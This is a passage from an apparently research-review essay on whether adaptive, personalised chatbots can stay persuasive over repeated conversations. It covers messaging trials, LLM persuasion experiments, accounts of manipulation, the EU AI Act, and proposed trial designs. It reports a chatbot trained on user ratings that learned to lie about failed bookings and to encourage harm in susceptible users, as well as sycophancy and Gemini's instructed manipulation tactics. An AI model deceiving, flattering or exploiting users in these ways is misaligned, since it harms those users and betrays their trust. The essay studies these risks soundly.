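The step counts are less impressive. The algorithm's group began with the lowest count and finished about level with the other two. The gap was even wider on the first day, when that group averaged 2,277 steps, the random group 3,471 and the third group 3,701. The starting differences in the fitted model were not statistically significant, as expected with random assignment. But a group that starts low by chance tends to rise whatever messages it gets, and this could account for some of the gain.

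The algorithm also sent more texts. It sent no motivational message on 9% of days, compared with 24% in the random group, and no feedback message on 6% of days, compared with 20%. Part of its advantage may therefore come from sending more messages rather than better ones. Among people who joined through public clinics, the algorithm's group clearly improved faster than the others, but among people who joined online the difference was not significant.

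The trial is still the best evidence here that an adaptive system can keep working for months when varied messages alone do not. A larger trial that sent every group the same number of texts would make that evidence much more convincing. It would also need to report how the effect of each text changed over time, because people who had taken up walking as a habit could keep increasing their step counts even as they responded less to individual messages.

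### Adaptive messages for millions of people

Companies can run much larger trials. Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, who developed Duolingo's recovering bandit, reported in 2020 that it increased the app's daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%.

Duolingo had previously picked its reminders at random from a pool, so learners already got some variety. The algorithm avoided repeating recent reminders and also learned which ones suited which learners. "Time for" plus the language's name worked very well for people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English. It is therefore unclear from the overall gain how much came from slowing habituation and how much from better matching. Staff also kept adding new reminders, after testing each on a small number of learners.

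In *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026) report an 11-month trial that shows what can happen when people stop supplying new material. The trial covered 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app, with 90% randomly assigned to software agents and 10% to the delivery company's ordinary messages. All three researchers work for Aampe, which makes the messaging system, so they had an interest in the result.

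The agents put together each message from parts that marketers had written, such as greetings and offers, and chose when and by which channel to send it. They learned from what each person did in response. Marketers kept revising the parts and the strategy for the first four months, and then the agents worked alone with a fixed set of those parts for the next seven. The table shows the agents' lift, the percentage difference from the group that received ordinary messages.

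| | Marketers refreshed the content | Agents worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Days on which people opened the app from a notification** | +65.3% | +57% |
| **Days with any positive engagement** | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| **Days with a conversion, such as an order** | +0.3% | +0.2% |

The lift rose while marketers were refreshing the content, levelled off for about four months after they stopped, and declined towards the end. This would happen if people were slowly getting used to a fixed library, even one the agents kept recombining. But all the users went through the two phases in the same order, so other changes over the year could have contributed. For instance, the people who were easiest to win back may have returned early, or the delivery company may have improved its ordinary messages.

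Conversions barely changed. With the agents working alone, the margin of error was 0.27 percentage points, so the true effect may have been zero. Even the earlier figure of 0.3% means only three extra days with a conversion for every thousand. The increase was larger, at 1.2%, in one part of the business that the company considered important. Many of the extra taps on notifications may have come from people who would have opened the app anyway, which would explain why such a large rise in taps produced so little extra activity.

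### Why a lasting lift can hide habituation

Jeunen and colleagues conclude that the agents prevented the steep decay that marketers often see with fixed campaigns. The lift alone cannot establish this, because it compares two groups that may both be habituating. Suppose that in the first month ordinary messages get taps from 200 people in every 10,000 and the agents' messages get taps from 330, a lift of 65%. If both groups then become half as responsive, the numbers fall to 100 and 165, and the lift is still 65%.

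If the ordinary messages wore out faster than the agents' messages, the lift would grow even while both were losing their effect. A lasting lift shows that the agents kept an advantage, but not how much people habituated. To measure habituation, the company would need to publish the response rates themselves and compare people who had received many messages with similar people who had just started receiving them.

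The exercise trials avoid this problem because they repeatedly compared sending a message with sending nothing in the same people. If the difference between the two shrinks over time, the messages are losing their effect, whatever the reason. The decline was also easiest to see in these trials.

### Attention, action and belief

Variety slowed the loss of attention to security warnings, and agents that varied and adapted their messages kept an advantage in taps for months. The effects on actions that took more than a tap were much smaller. *Drink Less* got people to open the app but not to stay with it, and the marketing agents got far more taps but hardly any more orders. The warnings were the main exception, because students who noticed a forbidden permission already knew what to do. Walking may be another exception, if a larger trial confirms the algorithm's advantage.

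None of the trials measured belief, which repetition can strengthen even as attention fades.

Most of the participants had also chosen the goal that the messages served. They had downloaded an app to drink less or learn a language, or had joined a study about exercise. Even the lapsed customers had once used the delivery app. Trials that remind people of their own plans are weak evidence about how much variety would help a chatbot change someone's vote or sell them an investment they had never considered.

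## What a chatbot gains from knowing the user

The apps in those trials had little information about their users beyond step counts, taps and finished lessons. A chatbot's users also tell it what they want, what worries them and why the last argument didn't persuade them. If that information keeps a chatbot persuasive for longer, it supports step three of the four-step argument. Chatbots can use the information through four techniques, often all called personalisation, which differ in how they could counter habituation.

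### Four uses of what a person reveals

The simplest technique is to put facts about the user into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it writes. Stating that the user is a 34-year-old nurse who votes Labour changes which arguments the model is likely to produce. These facts stay the same from day to day, so a system that relies on them alone is fixed. It may start with a better appeal, but it will keep using that appeal after the nurse has tired of it.

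Memory adds notes on earlier conversations to the prompt, as in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. The chatbot can then avoid repeating itself if the notes cover what it said as well as facts about the user. To avoid what the user has tired of, it also needs notes on how they responded.

A chatbot can adjust to the user within a conversation without stored notes, because the model processes the whole conversation before each reply. If the user calls an argument silly, the next reply can concede the point or try a different argument. This could slow wear-out during that conversation, but the adjustments won't carry over to later ones unless they are saved in memory.

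When developers train a model on users' ratings or other outcomes, well-received replies become more likely for everyone. The model could learn general signs of boredom this way, and what tends to revive interest. But it could not learn that one user is fed up with its jokes unless it also had notes on that user.

A system that combined the last three would be the hardest for habituation to stop, and popular products already have some of the parts. Velez and colleagues modelled their experimental platform on assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and note that real chatbots often draw on past conversations and inferences about the user. An assistant with access to someone's email and calendar could learn far more about that person than the chatbots in most persuasion experiments, which get a short questionnaire at most.

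### A small gain from personal facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of these techniques. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

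The team then compared ways of making the models more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Training open models to choose persuasive replies | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

Training after a model's initial development raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. The successful training method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the user's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of one small open model from about 6 points to about 9. Commercial models gained about 0.6 points on average.

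Hackenburg and colleagues tried personalisation in three ways, none of which ever added as much as 1 point. They gave the model the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with such details and nine demographic and political facts, and supplied the same information to the reward model.

Knowing the user may add little because a chatbot can make so many claims. When told to use facts, the more persuasive of two GPT-4o versions made over 25 checkable claims per conversation. Suppose that one argument in ten would move a particular person. A persuader who makes one argument, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of moving that person. One who makes 25 different arguments has a 93% chance of including at least one that works (1 − 0.9²⁵), so knowing in advance which would work helps little.

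That strategy uses up arguments quickly. A chatbot that makes 25 arguments on Monday has fewer new ones for Tuesday, when a record of which ones had worked might be more useful. The gain of 0.43 points was measured within single conversations, so it cannot show whether personalisation becomes more valuable once the obvious arguments have lost their effect.

### The debate experiment and its correction

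*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

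People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who didn't have them. This means that if you compared one person from each group, and they had been persuaded to different degrees, the one who had debated GPT-4 would be the more persuaded 64.4% of the time. The earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), put the increase in odds at 81.7%, with 820 participants.

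This figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of facing GPT-4 instead of a person. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%. The article originally reported this gain as significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase (*p* = 0.07), and they now say the comparison cannot establish that personalisation helped.

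The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, too few to tell a large benefit of personalisation from a negligible one. They also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. With so little room, picking the right argument may matter more than in a conversation with 25 claims, although neither team tested this.

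Other results are also mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven sub-studies in which ChatGPT wrote effective messages tailored to traits such as personality and political orientation. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a political experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which messages tailored to as many as nine attributes did no better on average than a good generic one. The survey argues that a personalised persuader can do everything a generic one can and more, so researchers should ask which kind of personalisation helps and by how much. That is true of an ideal persuader, but a real model that learns someone's age and religion may guess wrong about what they care about.

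### Better than experts, but for how long?

Chatbots can be very persuasive without knowing much about the person. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies published up to May 2025 and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, but newer models have since outperformed people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 comparison led by Hackenburg, AI changed political opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. It also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. It persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraising canvassers did.

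The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written, did not significantly improve their results. The AI stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This suggests that the AI won more through the number of claims it made than through any insight into the person.

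Many of those claims could be false without users noticing. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied, so such conversations offer little basis for learned distrust.

The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk to 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The researchers call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound these effects.

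Suppose a conversation shifts someone's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any shift survives until the next conversation a month later. If every conversation works as well as the first, the total shift rises towards 16.7 points. If each is half as effective as the one before, the total is 10 points after the first conversation, 9 after the second, 6.1 after the third and 3.7 after the fourth. Habituation, or anything else that weakens later conversations this quickly, would therefore make a strong persuader weak within months.

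In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect of brief mentions seemed to fade much faster. Covert persuasion had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to discuss universal basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening in the last week and 0.034 among everyone. The researchers chose these groups after the fact, and people who discuss money and work may differ from others, so the pattern is only suggestive.

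### Training on what users reward

A chatbot could also become more effective with particular people because its developers train it on users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of training with simulated users. The chatbot, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, held short conversations with other language models, which played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, then repeated the cycle with the updated version.

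Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket, because they gave worse ratings when it admitted the error. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it.

The team then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background details implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harm in the susceptible users and treat the rest properly, even when the details that distinguished the two groups didn't mention gullibility.

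Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings but backfired in the booking task, where the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

The users were all simulated, and the researchers had written each user's weaknesses into its instructions. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, because training on longer ones was unstable. The simulated users therefore had no time to grow tired or suspicious of the chatbot. The experiment shows that a model can learn which kinds of people to exploit, but not that it can adapt as one person's reactions change.

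Later work has tested parts of this. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on real people's changes of opinion, and one version also used their personal details. Those details added less than 1 point to the average change of opinion. This is somewhat reassuring, but an average can hide a susceptible minority. If the whole pooled gain of 0.43 points came from 2% of people, each of them would have moved by an extra 21.5 points.

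*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines a related danger, that models become misaligned when they compete for audiences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on human preferences can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with users, and cites earlier work suggesting that people rate agreeable answers more highly. None of this work has shown a chatbot learning to single out susceptible people among real users.

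### Flattery and changes of opinion

Because training can reward agreement, a chatbot that adapts to its user may become more pleasant without becoming more persuasive. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) examined this in a study of 616 British adults, most of whom had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism. In some conversations the researchers told the model to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, in others that it had gone too far, and in the rest they gave it no position. A control group recorded their views without talking to the model.

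The "not far enough" version moved opinions 0.96 points towards its position on an 11-point scale, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points towards its own. The version with no assigned position still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The team also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic, for instance by softening every disagreement until it no longer challenged the user. Sycophancy was not associated with changes of opinion, but people in sycophantic conversations felt better about the exchange, thought the model agreed with them more and found it more persuasive. Their impression of having been persuaded was therefore a poor guide to whether their opinions had changed.

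The evidence that flattery doesn't persuade is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o was sycophantic in roughly nine conversations out of ten, which left few non-sycophantic ones for comparison. The margin of error for the link between sycophancy and opinion was about half a point either way, more than the whole effect of the "too far" version. The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random, so the model may have flattered people more when its arguments were weaker, which could hide a real effect.

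When a chatbot adapts to a user, the user can end up influencing the chatbot more than it influences them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read a language model's statement on a controversial topic or debate the topic with a chatbot. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's stated position shifted towards theirs. Giving the chatbot personal information increased both shifts. Personalisation therefore doesn't guarantee influence over the user, since a model trained to please may use personal information to agree with them.

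Flattery might still matter over weeks by bringing people back for more conversations, each of which is another chance to persuade them. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who came to see flattery as manipulation and stopped chatting with the AI, using it only for practical tasks. Others may notice the flattery and keep chatting. One user in that study warned, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

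### Learning one person's resistance

None of the studies described here has tested on real people a chatbot that learns over weeks what one person resists and changes its approach to persuade them. But research on personalisation over time has begun. Velez and colleagues cite *Tailored to you*, a 2026 paper by Akbulut and colleagues on the longitudinal effects of personalising language models.

Several experiments have included part of such a system. Velez and colleagues asked people who already used another assistant to bring a summary from it, so their chatbot began with some knowledge of those users. But they don't describe any way for it to learn which arguments a user had rejected. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a chatbot with memory did not keep its appeal any better than one without, but it used its notes for conversation rather than persuasion.

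Even recognising that someone is losing interest may be difficult. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a 14-day study of PAIR, a companion that remembered earlier sessions. People's opening messages became 3.4% shorter each day, or about 36% over the whole study. But people used PAIR about as often as before, and their average rating of its helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They seem to have learned how little they needed to write, but a system that took short messages as a sign of boredom would have changed its approach.

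The most complete design, described in *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), is a system for selling car insurance. It keeps four kinds of notes on each customer: what happened in earlier sessions, which tactics worked, how receptive the customer seemed, and what concessions each side made. A language model drafts three replies at each point in past conversations. A referee model scores them, and the system stores the best one with an explanation of why it suits that customer. In a new conversation, the system adds the relevant notes and explanations to the prompt, so it can adapt without further training.

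MERIT uses 60 invented customers whose insurance renewals span more than ten years. Language models wrote most of their conversations, with some contributions from human annotators. The system's replies scored up to 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal, but no real customer had to decide whether to buy.

The way Kirti and colleagues generated these histories also leaves out much of what makes habituation difficult for a persuader. Their software chose each sales tactic with a probability proportional to

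habit weight × fit with the current situation

The habit weight depends on the customer and the previous tactic. It rises slightly when recent exchanges go well and falls slightly when they go badly. Unlike the state in the ROGUE bandit model, it does not recover when a tactic goes unused. A customer who was tired of hearing about the insurer's reliability in 2019 might be open to it again in 2022, but the weight would stay low until the tactic happened to be used again and worked.

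## How to tell manipulation from persuasion in data

A real customer who renewed a policy after talking to a system like MERIT might have been tricked, or might have learned that the policy was good. The sale would look the same in the insurer's records. Most persuasion experiments have a similar limitation, because researchers ask for people's opinions before and after a conversation and report the difference, which shows how much their opinions changed but not why. A doctor who explains the evidence on smoking and a swindler who invents a miracle cure might both shift a patient's opinion by 10 points.

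An unchanged opinion doesn't rule out manipulation. The attempt may have failed, or it may have been meant to prevent a change, as when a chatbot makes a user feel guilty about cancelling a subscription. Researchers could detect that influence only by comparing users who got the appeal with similar users who didn't.

### What makes influence manipulative

Broadly, manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion and coercion, but they have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main proposals and the objections to each.

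Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A chatbot with a secret sponsor fits this definition. But guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure also seem manipulative, and they are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions rather than the influence itself, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither.

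Another proposal is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages but hardly any everyday manipulation. If it is broadened to cover every non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation too. Jason Hanna, Moti Gorin and others suggest instead that manipulation makes people's reasoning worse, or deliberately fails to track good reasons, even when it doesn't bypass their reasoning.

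Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone believe something false, pay attention to the wrong things or feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator must think the belief or emotion is faulty, or whether it must actually be faulty. The second version is easier to apply to a chatbot because researchers don't have to work out what the model believes.

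Emotional blackmail can work without deceiving anyone, so it isn't obviously a form of trickery. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that a single account can cover both pressure and trickery.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulative AI outputs as those likely to change or reinforce people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. An output can meet this definition even if whoever produces it does not intend the damage.

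They also separate harm done by the process of influence from harm done by its outcome. An AI system might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. The outcome is harmful even though the system didn't manipulate them. A false scare story might get someone to give up smoking, which is a good outcome of a harmful process. Persuasion and manipulation often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites medical evidence and also shames a client about their body.

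### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under certain conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
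2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. It can apply even if nobody intended the harm, including when a system picked up manipulative techniques in training. In judging whether harm is significant, the Commission considers its severity, duration and reversibility, the number of people affected, their vulnerability and any cumulative effects. Cumulative effects matter for chatbots because psychological harm can build up over many conversations.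 A separate ban covers the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances.

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises it, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it explains the system's objectives and how it works. Under *Recital 29* of the Act, legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation did not roll back any rule already in force.

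An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions therefore falls well short of the legal test, which also requires evidence of a prohibited technique, a worse-informed decision and likely significant harm.

### Turning the definitions into measurements

The most direct evidence that an adviser has given people faulty beliefs is that they move towards false answers. To measure this, researchers need questions with known answers and a comparison group that answers alone, as in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. But this measure can't distinguish manipulation from persuasion by itself, because an honest adviser may be mistaken and a dishonest one may invent evidence for a true answer.

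How far advice moves accuracy also depends on where accuracy starts. In that quiz, people working alone got 70.2% right, so an adviser could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points but lower it by as much as 70.2. Claude's lies moved accuracy further than its truthful advice did, yet the truthful advice produced 41% of the largest possible gain, and the lies only 22% of the largest possible loss.

Choices against a person's own goals are closer to what Hanna and Gorin have in mind. Before the first conversation, researchers could ask people what they want from a savings account. If someone wants access to the money at any time but then locks it away for five years, the adviser may have impaired their reasoning. People also make such choices without advice, so this measure needs a comparison group too. Some people will change their goals for good reasons, perhaps after realising they already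 have enough cash for emergencies. A skilled manipulator might also change the goal first, so that the later choice fits it.

Researchers can test for hidden influence by revealing everything after the choice, including who paid the adviser, what instructions it had and which facts it left out, and then asking whether the person would choose the same again. If the influence depended on secrecy, many people should change their minds. However, some may defend a bad choice to avoid admitting that a chatbot fooled them, and others may abandon a good one because they resent the secrecy. Researchers could estimate the effect of resentment by revealing a hidden purpose to people who had received sound advice. The test would be less useful for detecting open pressure, such as nagging, because people already knew about it when they gave in.

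Later regret can reveal harm that nobody foresaw, but it depends partly on luck. An investor may regret choosing a sensible fund because the market fell, or be delighted with a reckless one because it rose. People who never find out that they had bad advice won't regret following it, and others may get used to the results of a bad choice. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that an adviser behaved well.

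Researchers can also look for manipulative tactics in transcripts, which can show that a chatbot attempted manipulation even if the user resisted. It is hard to decide which tactics to count, because a frightening description of lung cancer may be a fair warning to a smoker, while true facts chosen to favour one side may be manipulative without containing an obvious tactic. Asking users whether the chatbot seemed manipulative doesn't solve this, because it measures their persuasion knowledge and misses any manipulation they didn't notice.

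### What Google DeepMind measured

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) both searched for tactics and measured belief and behaviour. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement.

A third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and told it not to deceive the others or invent misinformation.

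A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the covert goal. The researchers also recorded whether people strengthened or reversed their original view and whether they would act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

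The instructions to manipulate more than tripled how often the model used the tactics, but made little difference to the results. On policy, both versions of the model influenced beliefs and willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. On investments, the instructions helped the model only when it was strengthening views that people already leaned towards. On supplements, they helped it reverse people's preferences, while the version without them was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

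The comparison between the two versions is the most informative about manipulation, because both had covert goals but only one was instructed to use manipulative tactics. The comparison with the cards measures persuasion of every kind, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call that measure "persuasive efficacy". Google DeepMind (2026) announced that the AI was least effective at "harmfully manipulating" people on health topics. But the health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so the AI had a higher standard to beat.

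People were less likely to shift in the direction the model intended in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it disparaged other groups. The model may have started appealing to fear when people were already resisting, so this doesn't establish that fear backfires.

The results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. A model that passes such a test in Britain could therefore still be more influential elsewhere.

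The experiments could not demonstrate harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to inflict real harm on participants, so they used invented funds and supplements. Choosing the riskier fund was not clearly against a participant's interests. Ethical experiments will usually have to rely on indirect evidence for the fourth legal condition, harm. The law allows this because it covers harm that is reasonably likely.

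According to Akbulut and colleagues, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related risks in public documents about their models. Many existing tests use no human participants. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns, such as sycophancy and ploys to keep users talking, while PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. These tests can show how a model behaves, but not whether it would succeed in manipulating anyone.

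### Duller, wiser or easier to mislead

Movement towards true and false answers is easy to measure repeatedly, so it can show how people's judgement changes over weeks. Suppose people get 70% of questions right on their own. In week 1, an adviser raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points when it is truthful and lowers it by 15 when it is deceptive. The table shows three possible results in week 4. Compliance is the share of answers that match the adviser's recommendation, and the averages assume half the advice is truthful.

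| | Week 1 | General dulling | Better discernment | Eroded resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of truthful advice on accuracy** | +10 | +5 | +10 | +10 |
| **Effect of deceptive advice on accuracy** | −15 | −7.5 | −5 | −20 |
| **Compliance with truthful advice** | 80% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| **Compliance with deceptive advice** | 45% | 37.5% | 35% | 50% |
| **Average compliance** | 62.5% | 56.25% | 57.5% | 65% |
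| **Average effect on accuracy** | −2.5 | −1.25 | +2.5 | −5 |

Average compliance falls by about the same amount when people become less responsive to all advice as when they become more discerning. The difference is 1.25 points, which noise in a real study could easily hide. But people who have become less responsive are still slightly worse off with the adviser than without it, while people who have become more discerning now benefit from it.

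The difference is clearer from how honest the adviser must be to do more good than harm. If *p* is the share of its advice that is truthful, the gains and losses in week 1 balance when

10*p* = 15(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.6. The adviser therefore helps people overall only if it is truthful more than 60% of the time. General dulling halves both effects, so the threshold stays at 60%. Better discernment lowers it to 33%, and eroded resistance raises it to 67%.

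Average compliance also depends on the mix of advice. If only a third of the advice were truthful, the average would be 50% whether people had become less responsive to all advice or better at telling true from false. If the adviser became more honest between week 1 and week 4, average compliance could rise even though people responded to each kind of advice just as before. Researchers therefore need to report compliance with true and false advice separately.

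Averages can also hide differences between people. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, some people followed Claude's recommendation on only 10% of questions and others on all of them. A stable average over several weeks could include both people who are starting to ignore the adviser and people who are becoming easier to mislead.

The pattern doesn't establish the cause. Blanket distrust could produce general dulling as easily as habituation could, and apparent discernment might only mean that the adviser argued less well for false claims, as some models did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. If habituation caused the dulling, an adaptive system that varied its messages should move the effects back towards +10 and −15, increasing both the benefit of honest advice and the harm of dishonest advice.

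Many political and personal questions have no correct answer, so researchers can't score accuracy. They could instead randomly assign an adviser to use sound or flawed arguments for the same position, much as Claypool and colleagues compared strong arguments with weak ones. If both kinds became equally less persuasive over the weeks, people would have become less responsive in general. If only the flawed arguments became less persuasive, people would have become better at judging arguments.

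## Trial designs for influence over weeks and months

A direct test of the four-step argument would compare an adaptive persuader with a fixed one over many conversations with the same people. None of the studies described so far did that, but studies of walking apps, websites, medical training and political persuasion have already used most of the parts such a trial would need.

### The quantity to estimate

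If the argument is right, repeated persuasion should lose force more slowly when the persuader adapts. Let *A* be the adaptive system's average effect on people's opinions and *F* the fixed system's. The quantity of interest is

*D* = (*A* late − *A* early) − (*F* late − *F* early)

Suppose both systems move opinions by 10 points in the first week, but in the sixth week the adaptive one moves them by 8 points and the fixed one by 4. The adaptive system's effect has fallen by 2 points and the fixed system's by 6, so *D* is 4. If *D* were zero, adapting would not have slowed the decline.

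Researchers should also report the four effects separately. *D* would also be 4 if the fixed system's effect stayed at 10 and the adaptive system's rose to 14, even though repetition had weakened neither. Each effect is a difference from a neutral conversation. The neutral group cancels out of *D*, but without it researchers can't tell whether either system's effect is shrinking, which was the problem with the lasting lift in the marketing trial.

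*D* can also be misleading when the systems start at different strengths. If the adaptive system's effect falls from 12 to 6 and the fixed one's from 8 to 4, both have lost half their effect, yet *D* is −2, as if adapting had sped up the decline. Researchers can avoid this by running every persuasive arm on the same policy for the first week. The adaptive system would collect responses during that week and start adapting to them in the second.

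Using a new topic in each session also helps. A chatbot that argued for the same policy every day could lose its effect simply because the people it can persuade already agree. If the topics come in random order, the late ones are no harder on average than the early ones. To tell whether people become less responsive to all arguments or better at telling true claims from false ones, researchers could randomly assign the chatbot to argue for a true or a false answer in each session, as in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. New topics show whether people tire of the persuader. To study whether they also tire of a single claim, researchers could bring one topic back every week.

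### Five arms

In the neutral arm, people would talk to the same chatbot on the same schedule, but it would not try to persuade them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* notes that many studies use a group that receives no message to measure how attitudes drift on their own. A neutral conversation also controls for the effects of using a chatbot at all.

Those effects can be large. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version kept no information about the user, another remembered earlier sessions, and a third had a summary of the user's answers to a survey. In all three versions, repeated use was the main reason people changed their views of how competent and useful the chatbot was and how close they felt to it. If every version had been personalised, the researchers might have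 attributed these changes to personalisation.

The fixed persuader would follow the same instructions every day, such as opening with a statistic and ending with a question, and would keep no notes. It could still respond to what the user had just said, so the trial would measure the benefit of adapting between sessions, not within them.

The other three arms would use the same list of perhaps ten tactics. In one, the persuader would pick a tactic at random for each session. In the adaptive arm, it would pick based on the person's earlier responses. In the yoked arm, each person would get the sequence of tactics that the adaptive system had chosen for someone else. The table shows how comparing the arms divides up the 4-point advantage in the example above.

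| Arm | Change in effect from week 1 to week 6 | What this arm has that the one above lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | −6 | |
| **Random variation** | −4 | Variety |
| **Yoked** | −3 | The adaptive system's usual mix, order and timing of tactics |
| **Adaptive** | −2 | A sequence chosen for this person |

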